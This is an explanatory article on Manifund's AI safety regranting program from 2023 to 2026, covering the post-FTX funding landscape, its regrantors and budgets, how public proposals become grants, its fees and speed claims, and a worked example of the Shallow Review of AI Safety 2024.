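# Manifund's regranting program and public grant marketplace for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

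## What regranting is and how AI safety was funded when Manifund began

Manifund is a small American charity that runs a website where people publicly request money for their projects. Many of the projects are in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Visitors can read a request, question the person who made it and donate to the project. Since 2023 Manifund has also given budgets to selected individuals, who choose which AI safety projects to fund and post their reasons on the site. By Manifund's current count, 520 projects have received a total of $18 million, $5.64 million of it through these individuals.

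When Manifund launched its regranting program in July 2023, it defined regranting as a model in which a donor delegates grantmaking budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who decide which grants to make.

### A donor, an expert and a researcher

A donor with $50,000 to give may know too little about AI safety to tell a promising research plan from a poor one. In regranting, he gives the money to a charity and asks that an expert he trusts, called a regrantor, decide how to spend it, so he doesn't have to read proposals himself. A researcher the regrantor once supervised might then tell her that he needs $10,000 to live on for two months while he tests an idea about how language models store information. She knows his work and thinks the idea is worth trying, so she recommends the grant. The charity checks that the grant is legal and within its purposes, then pays the researcher directly,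 leaving $40,000 in the regrantor's budget.

The case for regranting is that experts can use what they already know about applicants, whereas a committee would have to get and check references for a stranger. But knowing applicants personally also makes favoritism easy, and researchers whom no regrantor has met benefit much less. Regrantors also don't need anyone else to agree with them. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, committee members score each application and the fund pays for those with a high enough average. Under regranting, one enthusiastic regrantor can fund a project that such a vote would reject, which helps if committees are too cautious but does harm if the regrantor is wrong. In the discussion under Manifund's announcement, a commenter who had served on the LTFF committee liked its averaging of votes and thought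 they did their best grantmaking in a team.

The charity is involved partly because US tax law lets donors deduct gifts to registered charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to researchers. In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and passes on donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Large funders use this arrangement too. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers the LTFF's grants, described the fund as part of a project fiscally sponsored by two charities, Effective Ventures in Britain and in the United States. Manifund asks large donors to cover a 5% fee for fiscal sponsorship. Some donors keep money for giving in a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account from which they recommend gifts, usually only to registered charities. They could not normally pay a researcher from the account, but they could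 give to Manifund, whose regrantors may support individuals and even companies.

Whether the $10,000 did any good depends on the counterfactual, or what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid the researcher a month later, the grant only let the work start a month sooner. Fast Grants, a fund for Covid-19 research, asked its recipients about this. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% of those who replied said that the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said that the grant had sped it up by "a few months". The recipients had good reason to think well of their funder, and no one can observe what would have happened without the money. Most claims about the effect of small grants rest on this kind of evidence.

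Many funders in this field also practice hits-based giving, accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. If the expert makes five grants of $10,000, and four achieve nothing but the fifth starts a lasting research group, a hits-based funder considers the $50,000 well spent, as long as the group would not have started anyway. In a review of its first year, Manifund applied the same idea to people, using "hits-based delegating" to mean giving budgets to a wide variety of regrantors, including many who had made few or no grants before.

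### Where a researcher could ask for money in early 2023

Most philanthropic money for AI safety came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which drew mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its median AI safety grant was about $250,000, and most of its money went to organizations.

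The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came second. It mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It usually held two rounds a year, in which several evaluators rated the applicants and software combined their ratings into recommended amounts. It spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022, with a median grant of $216,000 and an average of $390,000, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. An organization that missed one round could wait months for the next. The large grants and long waits made SFF a poor fit for an individual who needed $10,000.

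Asya Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. For example, it gave $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk. The median applicant heard back in 29 days, which is quick by the standards of academic funding, but some waited much longer. Bergal, then the fund's chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the mean wait across the fund's history was 54 days, and that the fund could not reliably answer urgent requests in time. It had gone from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. One applicant commented under the fund's report that they had applied at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the following four months and received no reply. The fund apologized for missing the emails.

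For most of 2022, the Future Fund was a fourth and much freer source of money. This philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened in February and by the summer had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including some $20 million for work on AI. FTX collapsed in November. In a resignation letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the fund's staff wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". People who had planned a year's work around a promised grant had to look for other funding, and some who had already received their grants wondered whether they should set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for funding.

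Estimates of the loss depend on how much FTX would have gone on to give. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put it at several hundred million dollars a year across all causes, compared with what people had expected before the collapse. The collapse also affected other funders. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most of its longtermist grantmaking, which focused on humanity's long-run future and included AI safety, but it still considered urgent requests. The LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Meanwhile, applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, roughly a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants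 that still met its standard.

The shortage of both money and grantmakers' attention affected small applicants most, who had one main place to apply. A new program with $2 million could do almost nothing to replace funding on FTX's scale, but if its grantmakers answered quickly, it could matter a good deal to someone who needed $10,000 within a month.

### From Manifold Markets to Manifund

The people who started Manifund had received money from the same funders. Their company, Manifold Markets, runs a website where users bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet reflects their combined estimate of how likely the event is. The LTFF paid Manifold's founders, Stephen Grugett, James Grugett and Austin Chen, $200,000 in February 2022. A regrantor at the Future Fund prompted the company's first investment round, and the Future Fund put in $1 million, for which Bankman-Fried's trading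 firm Alameda received shares.

In 2022 the company set up a charity, Manifold for Charity, so that traders could turn their play-money winnings into real donations. The Future Fund approved $500,000 for it around April, as Chen recalled in *What happened to impact markets* (2026). The collapse raised ethical questions about this money. By mid-2023 the charity had spent about $120,000 of it, and Manifund, which described the questions as "somewhat thorny", hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere. Manifund is the working name of Manifold for Charity and has never been a separate legal entity. The charity is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it may not give to political campaigns.

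The website had a different origin. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), had run a round of grants for his readers' projects and, Chen suspected, had hated picking the winners. He wanted to try impact certificates, which work like shares in a charitable project. An investor might fund the work by paying $1,000 up front for half the certificate. If a later funder judges the finished project a success and awards it a $4,000 prize, the investor collects $2,000. If the project wins no prize, the investor loses the $1,000. The funder therefore judges the project after the work is done, and investors bear the risk until then.

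Early in 2023 Alexander asked Manifold for a site to run the ACX mini-grants, a small trial limited to forecasting projects. Manifold's engineers were busy, so Chen brought in Rachel Weinberg, a programmer who was then his girlfriend and whom he married in mid-2023. They had a first version running in under two weeks. When Weinberg later became a regrantor too, a commenter objected that the founder's girlfriend, who was young and had no record in grantmaking, had $50,000 to give away. Chen replied that he and Weinberg each had such a budget mainly to test their own site. He added that he had first hired her on a six-week contract, after checking with Alexander and the charity's advisers. Weinberg became the full-time member of the two-person team. Chen handled fundraising and communications and still spent part of his week working for Manifold.

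The trial itself worked, and Alexander's $30,000 prize pool went to 20 projects between January and October. Spreading the idea was harder, because a certificate needs a founder, an investor and a funder willing to pay for work already done. Manifund found such funders the hardest to recruit. It also tried to sell certificates in essays entered in a $225,000 Open Philanthropy contest. Five essayists agreed, none of whom won, and Manifund rated the attempt two out of ten. In his 2026 account, Chen concluded that at a small scale the system "isn't really worth the complication", although he still thinks such markets are the best way to organize philanthropy at a large scale.

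The regranting program, which came to define Manifund for AI safety researchers, began with a request in May 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left the Future Fund, asked Chen and Weinberg whether they would organize regranting on the Future Fund's pattern, and he introduced them to a donor who wanted to pay for it. They had little else to do at the time, because the mini-grant projects were under way and the judging was months off, so they took it on partly to keep busy. They also hoped that regrantors might later invest in impact certificates. They already had a website, a charity and a way of paying people, and they knew from their own fundraising how slow funders had become since FTX failed.

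### The programs it drew on

Manifund says three earlier programs inspired it: Fast Grants, SFF's speculation grants and the Future Fund's regrants. It explains only the Future Fund's influence, but the designs of the other two suggest what it drew from them.

Fast Grants set a standard for quick grantmaking. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* describes grants of $10,000 to $500,000, with an application that should take 30 minutes and an answer within 48 hours. Fast Grants sent applications through a review process rather than to individuals with their own budgets, so the idea of regranting cannot have come from there. At its launch, Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation between regrantor and recipient.

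The speculation grants come closer. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* records that they began in 2022, when SFF gave about 20 volunteers a combined budget of roughly $4 million for requests that could not wait for the next round. Each volunteer decides alone and can do so within a week. The scheme's distinctive feature is a formula that raises or lowers each person's budget according to how SFF's evaluators later rate the grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives an example. Alice starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000, leaving $150,000. At the next main round, the evaluators compare her grant with the best dollar that anyone gave in that round and, on this scale, value her $50,000 at $33,000. Tallinn sets the total available for topping up all the budgets, here three times the total value of the grants on the same scale. Alice therefore gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000,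 and her budget becomes $249,000. At this multiple, any rating above about $16,700 would have left her with more than she began with.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised the program on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a commenter pointed out a possible flaw in the formula. If a rating cannot fall below zero, a harmful grant lowers a volunteer's rating no more than a useless one. Someone who wanted a bigger budget might then back a project with a one-in-ten chance of being brilliant, even if it was likely to do more harm than good. Manifund adopted the general idea but not the formula, letting donors raise the budgets of regrantors who did well. In an application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund argued that doing so would encourage good grants and give each regrantor a measurable record.

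Manifund took the basic plan from the FTX Future Fund. In February 2022, the fund invited 21 people to make grants within about six months, with budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars. It wanted grants that its own staff would have missed, and was less inclined to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported. Staff screened each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, and left regrantors to judge the merits. The fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial, and its regrantors had committed about $31 million by mid-June.

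Manifund kept the Future Fund's individual budgets, light screening and six-month term, but changed much of the rest. Its regrantors were volunteers, because Chen suspected that the Future Fund had created bad incentives by paying regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking. Manifund published the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons for every grant, while the Future Fund had not published its list of regrantors. Anyone could add to a Manifund regrantor's budget, whereas the Future Fund's money had all come from one rich backer.

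## The 2023 launch: donors, regrantors and budgets

Manifund announced its regranting program in early July 2023, about two months after Aschenbrenner suggested it. It planned to give away about $2 million through 14 regrantors. An anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D", provided $1.5 million. Most of the rest came from a general support grant of about $400,000 from SFF to Manifund. The round would end when the regrantors had spent the pool or after six months, whichever came first.

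Manifund invited proposals in AI safety, AI governance, forecasting, biological risks and "EA meta" (projects that support effective altruism itself). It expected to suit people and organizations looking for $1,000 to $200,000, but neither the causes nor the amounts were binding. Manifund reported that within a month, Chen and another regrantor had invested $40,000 in a startup that hoped to prevent tooth decay with modified bacteria, and three other regrantors had together given $310,000 to Apollo Research, a new AI safety organization.

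Manifund sponsored some regrantors, giving them budgets from money it had already raised. It only listed others on its site, and they had nothing to spend until users donated to their budgets. A listed regrantor with a good reputation could have built up a large budget this way, but donors preferred to pick projects themselves and put very little into regrantors' budgets that year. Anyone who wanted to direct at least $100,000 could also appoint their own regrantors, as D had done.

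### The regrantors of the first year

D's five regrantors had budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund thought five was too few for lively discussion or a broad range of grants, so it chose more regrantors itself and gave them about $50,000 each. Its review of the year doesn't list D's choices together, but they can be identified from the grants it describes. The table lists the 16 first-year regrantors who can be identified. Four of them joined after the launch, so two of the original 14 are missing from the table. Manifund has mentioned that some regrantors withdrew or were inactive.

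| Regrantor | Work at the time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic | Up to about $400,000 |
| Tristan Hume | Researcher at Anthropic, studying the inner workings of models | Up to about $400,000 |
| Adam Gleave | Head of FAR AI, a research nonprofit; formerly at the LTFF | Up to about $400,000 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Up to about $400,000 |
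| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI; formerly at the Future Fund | Up to about $400,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Ran a cryptocurrency fund and donated from his earnings | About $50,000, then $50,000 more |
| Isaak Freeman | Former director of Future Forum, a 2022 conference | About $50,000 |
| Ted Suzman | ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities | About $50,000 |
| Gavriel Kleinwaks | Project manager at 1Day Sooner, working on biosecurity | About $50,000 |
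| Austin Chen | Co-founder of Manifold and Manifund | About $50,000 |
| Rachel Weinberg | Manifund's programmer | About $50,000 |
| Qualy the Lightbulb | Pseudonymous | About $50,000; withdrew |
| Renan Araujo | Research manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organization | About $50,000; joined in July |
| Joel Becker | Organizer of effective altruist projects and a leading forecaster on Manifold | About $50,000; joined in July |
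| Ryan Kidd | Co-director of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers | About $50,000; joined by early August |
| Nuño Sempere | Researcher and forecaster | About $50,000; joined by September |

D chose people with strong credentials, while Manifund used its own money to bet on newcomers. Manifund received 15 applications within a week of the launch. It accepted two and shortlisted four. It chose Araujo partly for his contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America, where he might hear of projects that other funders would miss. Becker had many contacts in effective altruism and had made more profit than any other forecaster on Manifold. Other candidates, including specialists in European AI policy and in campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, went on a waiting list until Manifund could raise money for them.

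Vetting for the smaller budgets was light. In draft notes that summer, Manifund said it took an application, held an interview and checked with effective altruism's community health team, which handles complaints about people's conduct. It admitted that this was not rigorous and concluded that it should be more careful about raising budgets than about giving them out initially. That seems reasonable for budgets of $50,000, because a poor regrantor could waste only a small part of the pool and Manifund still had to approve each payment.

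The group was also closely connected. Hume directed $150,000 to MATS, Kidd's program. Manifund noted in its review that many MATS graduates go on to work at companies such as Anthropic, where Hume worked. Hume may have chosen MATS only because he knew from experience how good its graduates were, but an outsider could not easily tell whether that was the reason.

In the comments on the announcement, Weinberg wrote that she had at first told Chen she did not want her budget, and that no one would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere. She came to think that giving her the budget was right, and credited it with improvements such as better questions on the form where regrantors explain their grants. A commenter suggested that $10,000 would have been enough to test the site. Chen disagreed because $10,000 covers one or two months of someone's salary, which amounts to a single grant.

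Within weeks of the launch, by early August, Kidd had joined and Qualy the Lightbulb had withdrawn for personal reasons. Manifund also raised Abramovitch's and Hubinger's budgets by $50,000 each, doubling Abramovitch's, because both had started good grants, contacted promising applicants and reviewed public proposals. Three years later, Manifund wrote in *Who we'd like as regrantors* that it was happy with every past regrantor, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb".

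### A slow start and a rush at the end

A commenter on the announcement warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money. Chen replied that this was already one of his main worries, because the regrantors had had their budgets for a few weeks and were moving more slowly than he had expected. A week after the launch, Manifund had committed only about $70,000 across six grants. It suspected that regrantors were busy, that explaining grants in writing took time and that some were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for someone else to fund a project that several of them liked. It organized an evening of writing and feedback on July 19 and an online meeting for regrantors and applicants on July 30.

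Manifund caused part of the delay. In Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, Chen admitted to slow replies and asked applicants to send a reminder if they had heard nothing for a week. The payment company Wise had also closed Manifund's account, which made paying people abroad harder and more expensive.

Regrantors with smaller budgets were more active. According to Manifund, the 11 with about $50,000 each started 11 grants and supported 41, while D's five started five and supported 15, despite having more than three times as much money in total. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants to technical AI safety projects. Manifund's explanation was that well-known experts are busy and that $400,000 is too little to justify spending much time looking for projects. That can't be the whole reason, since people with an eighth as much money did more. Having free time, and perhaps still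 needing to earn a reputation as a grantmaker, probably mattered more than budget size.

Much of D's money was still unspent in December. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended enough grants in the last weeks of the year to use up their budgets, and the total came to more than Manifund had. This was possible because the regrantors' budgets added up to more than the pools that funded them. Five budgets of up to $400,000 could have come to $2 million, against a pool of $1.4 million, and eleven budgets of $50,000 came to $550,000, against a pool of $400,000. Manifund had set the smaller budgets expecting some of those regrantors to drop out, but it did not foresee the late rush from the larger ones. It turned down two recommendations that it would otherwise have approved, and later apologized to the applicants, whose hopes it may have raised.

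Manifund blamed the expiry date, which had encouraged regrantors to wait. The delay undercut the program's promise of speed. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in the last weeks of the year, and thought regrantors could have found slightly better projects earlier or funded the same ones sooner.

### Where the money went

Across all its programs, Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects in 2023. Grants totaling $2.012 million went to 54 projects, and the other 34 sold impact certificates for a total of $45,000. Individual donors and investors with no regranting budget supplied about $135,000 of the $2.06 million.

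Technical AI safety received $1.57 million for 27 projects, roughly three-quarters of the total. AI governance received $112,000 for ten projects, science and technology $118,000 for nine, and biosecurity $97,000 for four. Forecasting had the most projects, 35, but received only $76,000, because the certificate rounds had funded many small projects. Manifund counted some projects under more than one cause, so these figures overlap.

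The average technical project received about $58,000, compared with about $11,000 for the average governance project. This fits the choice of regrantors, since all five of D's worked mainly on AI and at least three were technical researchers. Manifund had listed AI governance as an eligible cause, but the regrantors' knowledge and contacts largely determined which projects received money. A donor who wanted to split a gift evenly between research and policy would have needed different regrantors.

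### Asking other funders for more

Manifund began looking for more money less than 12 hours after the launch. Chen asked Lightspeed Grants, another quick-grants program, for $500,000 to support "5-20 offbeat individuals". He wanted regrantors with less standing than D's regrantors, including some with no connection to effective altruism. About 60% of the money would go to new regrantors, 30% to those who had done well and 10% to operations, including salaries. He hoped to move about $10 million by the end of the year, five times what Manifund ended up moving. He also argued that if three or four regrantors became full-time grantmakers at established funders, that alone might justify the program's cost.

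In August, Chen and Weinberg made a larger request in Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023), asking Open Philanthropy for $5 million to spend as they saw fit. They meant to put $3 million into regrantors' budgets, $1.5 million into impact certificates and other experiments, and $0.5 million into salaries and running costs. They had 15 regrantors with budgets averaging $120,000, or $1.8 million in all, and wanted 25 with budgets averaging $200,000, or $5 million. The $3 million would have covered nearly all of the increase. They also hoped to hire a full-time grantmaker to assess both grants and regrantors. Their proposed experiments included a week of $1,000 grants, with a three-sentence application and an answer within 24 hours.

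In its application, Manifund offered Open Philanthropy a way to delegate some of its decisions. Manifund believed that regrantors already had a long list of projects better than the weakest ones the LTFF would fund. But it had few results to show so far. Its grants were only a few weeks old, and it had committed only about $0.8 million of the roughly $2.4 million raised since its start.

Sempere (2023), one of the new regrantors, publicly defended the application in *Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy*. He argued that Manifund's software was far better than that of EA Funds, the group of funds that includes the LTFF, and that Manifund might outdo EA Funds as thoroughly as Manifold had outdone an older forecasting site. He acknowledged that his $50,000 budget might bias him. He also thought that Manifund had yet to show its value, and that it was a serious drawback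 that Chen could do valuable engineering work elsewhere. He suggested comparing Manifund's 2023 grants with those of EA Funds, SFF and Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy did not provide the money. Manifund listed the application among its unsuccessful pitches of 2023, along with the one to Lightspeed and another to the startup investor Y Combinator for impact certificates. Manifund gave no reasons for any of the refusals.

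### Manifund's verdict on its first year

In its review of 2023, Manifund gave the larger regrantors 7 out of 10 and the smaller ones 8. It was pleased with its website and how quickly it paid people, and thought that publishing applications had gone very well. It also thought the grants were good, though it admitted that it could not easily judge decisions based on expertise it lacked. It was satisfied that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge had assessed it, the money had made the project possible or usefully faster, or it was an obviously good grant of the kind the LTFF makes. This is a low standard, because a grant that the LTFF would have made anyway meets the last condition but may have changed nothing.

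Fundraising was the main disappointment. Manifund had raised little for its own running costs and had attracted few of the technology founders and financial traders it wanted as donors. Chen and Weinberg also wondered whether they were attempting too much for a team of two. Two of the three board members had joined when the charity only passed on Manifold users' winnings, and Chen wanted to add people who knew the fields it had since entered. Manifund gave applicants only slightly better feedback than other funders did. Regrantors and recipients had little contact after a grant was paid, and Manifund offered recipients no other support.

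Manifund had also made two loans of $300,000, one to the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and one to AltX, Abramovitch's trading firm. It reported a good return on both and described them as a way to help organizations in its network. Abramovitch was also a regrantor whose budget Manifund had doubled, but the review did not discuss whether lending to his firm created a conflict of interest.

The only outside judgment in the review came from D, who had chosen the five largest regrantors. D looked over the grants in September, before the year-end rush, and found them somewhat better than expected. D was also open to paying for a second year.

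## How a public proposal becomes a paid grant

Every Manifund regrant has a public page. The applicant describes the project there, regrantors and other donors pledge money to it, and Manifund checks the project before sending a payment.

### The proposal and its two amounts

Anyone can post a proposal. Most of Manifund's grants fall under ten listed causes, from technical AI safety to animal welfare, but it accepts any project that benefits the public and that a US charity may legally fund. Applicants describe the project's goals, how they will spend the money, their team and its track record, and their other funding. They also write a premortem, imagining that the project has failed and explaining the likely causes and consequences. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson found the premortem especially helpful in a proposal from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on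 AI risk management, but he suspected that applicants could easily write one that avoids a project's real weaknesses.

The applicant then sets a deadline, a minimum funding amount, and a funding goal. The minimum is the smallest sum with which the project can go ahead, and the goal is the full sum the applicant wants. Suppose a researcher sets a minimum of $8,000 and a goal of $17,000. If donors have pledged only $6,000 by the deadline, she gets nothing. If they have pledged $8,000, she can start on a small version of the project, and further pledges pay for a larger one. The minimum protects donors from funding a project too small to be useful, but an applicant who sets it too high may lose money that people were willing to give.

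A proposal's funding goal can also affect donors. When the research organization Apart asked for $1 million to keep going, the regrantor Gavin Leech wondered whether such a large target made each donation seem smaller. He also thought showing the full amount was the honest thing to do.

A pledge is a conditional offer until the project reaches its minimum funding. Manifund explains this on each proposal's page, including that of *For building my thing 17 dont wanna go to college*, a 17-year-old's request for money to build open-source software, which had received no pledges. If a project never becomes active, the money stays in the donor's Manifund account.

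Regrantors can't withdraw the money in their budgets, because the original donors have already given it to charity. At one point, Leech's account held $89,500. He had offered $4,500 of it to Apart, and the other $85,000 was free for other projects. If Apart's proposal had failed, he could have offered the $4,500 to someone else.

### Pledges and the reasons for them

A regrantor supports a project by entering an amount and writing a comment. The form prompts for the reasons for the grant, any reservations, how the regrantor chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. Several regrantors can each pay part of a project's budget.

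The answers can be frank. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd explained his grant to PIBBSS, a research organization whose interests include agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems behave) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He wrote that he had not examined how PIBBSS selected its applicants. He also called his donation "not very counterfactual", because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a track record. He still thought the grant was meaningful because the large funders had been moving away from both fields.

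Leech also commented on a $10,000 grant to a philosopher who wanted to train AI models in a way inspired by virtue ethics and had been turned down by the usual funders. The best reason for the grant was that Leech had worked with him on two machine learning papers and rated his experimental skills highly. Without that knowledge, Leech wrote, he would have worried about how little machine learning the proposal contained. He expected the philosopher to have trouble getting the results noticed. Their working relationship was also a conflict of interest, and Leech disclosed that the philosopher had worked on several projects at Leech's company.

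Some comments are less thorough. Leech gave $500 to a pilot experiment on reducing people's need for sleep and wrote only "strong team with nose in the game" as an explanation. Reviews of larger grants take time to write, and Kidd noted on Manifund that he had copied part of one from a recent, related grant.

### Why Manifund has the final say

Legally, a regrantor only recommends a grant. The donors have given their money to Manifund, which owns it and is responsible for how it is spent. If Manifund simply passed the money to whomever a donor named, the donor would in effect be making a private gift and could not deduct it. Manifund wrote in an early version of its rules that regrantors "independently make grant decisions", but later wrote, more carefully, that they recommend grants, which it reviews.

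Donors who add to a regrantor's budget also can't veto the regrantor's choices. Manifund's *Ways to give* says consulting them would take everyone's time without making the grants much better.

Before getting any money, the recipient signs a grant agreement, which appears on the project's page once the proposal is public. *Process for selecting grantees*, which Manifund published under its legal name, Manifold for Charity, quotes the agreement's main terms. Recipients may spend the money only on charitable purposes, such as science or education. They may not use it to support or oppose a political candidate, enrich themselves improperly or encourage people to break the law. Almost all also promise not to lobby for or against legislation, though Manifund occasionally drops this requirement, as long as its total lobbying spending stays within the limit that tax law sets for charities.

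Manifund then checks that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission. The check is fairly light. Manifund usually reads the proposal with these rules in mind and looks the recipient up online. For grants of $10,000 or more, it also draws on what the donors or regrantors know about the recipient. It could miss a false claim about someone's education, particularly on a small grant. Readers can also object, and Manifund paused two of its first 160 or so grants because outsiders raised concerns. Manifund leaves it to regrantors and donors to judge how much good a project will do.

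Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason, but it expects to defer to its regrantors most of the time. It has become stricter about regrantors who fund their own work. The early rules allowed this with extra scrutiny. Manifund now allows it only "in certain circumstances" and generally won't let regrantors pay their own salaries. The rules still give regrantors a lot of discretion. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his regranting budget to the center's own platform for articles about AI.

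Manifund publishes all its grants, so it also sends applicants who need secrecy to other funders. Again, it has been flexible in practice, accepting a $200,000 grant from Leopold Aschenbrenner to the research organization Epoch AI although the proposal left out most of the details for confidentiality.

### Payment and reports

Once Manifund approves a grant, it credits the money to the recipient's Manifund account. The recipient then requests a withdrawal, and Manifund sends the money to their bank. Paying out grants is more work than it sounds. Scott Alexander paid out the first round of ACX Grants himself, wrote that "sending money is terrible", and had Manifund handle the payments for later rounds. Manifund often quotes that remark to potential donors.

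Manifund asks recipients for updates while they work and, when they finish, a final report with their results, any major changes from the original proposal and a breakdown of spending. The proposal stays on the same page, so readers can easily compare what the applicant promised with what they delivered. But recipients report on their own work, so the reports are better evidence of what they produced than of how good it was.

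### Fees and speed

Manifund pays for its work partly by taking 5% of donations, though the arrangement varies. If someone gives $100,000 to the general regranting fund, Manifund may keep up to $5,000 of it. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund instead asked large donors to add 5%, so a $100,000 donor would pay $105,000 and the full $100,000 would go to regrantors. *Regranting in 2026* again asks donors to contribute 5% to Manifund's operating budget. If every donor had paid the extra 5% on the $2.25 million raised by the time of the 2025 announcement, Manifund would have received about $112,500.

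Manifund prefers the fee to separate fundraising because the fee shows whether donors think the service is worth its cost. If they don't, Manifund argues, it should stop offering the service. This test is sensible only if the fee comes close to covering the costs. In 2023, Manifund also asked Open Philanthropy for $0.5 million for salaries and running costs.

In 2025, Manifund wrote that, when necessary, it could get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. At launch, it had promised two weeks. Manifund still advertises grants in "days instead of weeks" on its current website.

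The claim is plausible, since one regrantor can decide alone and Manifund's check is short. But Manifund gave no figures for how long its grants usually take, and "when necessary" suggests that a week is possible for urgent cases rather than the average. The week also starts only when a regrantor recommends the grant. Before that, an applicant might wait months for a regrantor to take an interest, or never find one.

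This makes comparisons with other funders difficult. In a discussion with Chen in late 2024, Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy quoted its application form for this kind of work, where it promised most decisions within three months. Chen replied that Manifund's latest application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund had taken about five months, compared with two or three in earlier years. Both periods run from application to decision, while Manifund's week starts after the regrantor has decided. Manifund is probably still faster for someone whom a regrantor already knows and wants to support, but nobody has shown that it is faster for a stranger.

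### Proposals that regrantors find and proposals they request

The difference between these two kinds of applicant comes from the program's design. At the launch, Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between a regrantor and a recipient, rather than with the recipient posting a proposal and waiting for donors, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

When a regrantor finds the project first, the proposal is partly a formality. Regrantors can even write it for the recipient, which ordinary donors can't do. In 2025, for example, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked the research organization Forethought to apply. He then gave it $200,000 of the $365,000 it received from five regrantors, according to Manifund. Manifund encourages regrantors to find projects by asking colleagues for leads, inviting proposals on a subject or holding prize contests. In 2026,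 Manifund planned to look for applicants itself, possibly by building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to work out who should apply.

Open proposals help people whom no regrantor would have thought to approach, and they help regrantors quickly find small projects that need money. But an applicant without contacts has only the proposal to persuade a regrantor. Leech, whose review of AI safety research is the example below, had the advantage of a well-received first edition.

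### An example: the Shallow Review of AI Safety 2024

In 2023, Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb, worked with a collaborator to summarize every active AI safety project they could find. They described each project's goals, contributors, funding and output. The review was popular, especially as an introduction for newcomers, but they did it unpaid and could not find a funder to pay them afterwards.

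In late 2024, before he became a regrantor himself, Leech, in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, asked for money to update it. He offered three versions:

| Price | What donors would get |
|---|---|
| $8,000 | 80 hours' work: a quick look at everything, using the 2023 categories and relying on readers to correct mistakes |
| $13,000 | Much more checking of details, and more commentary |
| $17,000 | A section on academics and others outside the usual AI safety circles, and a polished report for policymakers |

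All the money would go on wages. In what appears to be the space for the premortem, Leech wrote only "N/A".

According to Manifund, Nanda pledged $8,000, which met the minimum. He thought a list of research areas with the key links was valuable to newcomers, and Leech had convinced him that enough people read the old one to justify keeping it up to date. But he wasn't sure that much had changed since 2023, so he paid only for the basic version. He expected it to contain more errors than a more expensive one, but thought readers would catch most of them. He was happy for others to pay for more. Kidd also contributed, bringing the regrantors' total to $9,000.

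Chen mentioned the proposal in a post on the EA Forum, where Putz saw it. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research* records the $5,000 grant that followed. Other donors gave $12,000 through Manifund, including $10,000 from one person. Leech received $26,000 in total, $9,000 more than the most expensive version of his proposal. He had already asked people to stop sending money when Putz announced Open Philanthropy's grant. Chen formally approved the project within about a month of Nanda's pledge, but the pledges had evidently been enough for Leech to start work before then.

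Manifund presents this as a case of a small regrant attracting larger funders. In 2026, it wrote that Chen's post had led Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to "fund the rest". That is an exaggeration, since Open Philanthropy paid $5,000 of the $18,000 given beyond Nanda's grant, and a private donor had already offered to cover the shortfall.

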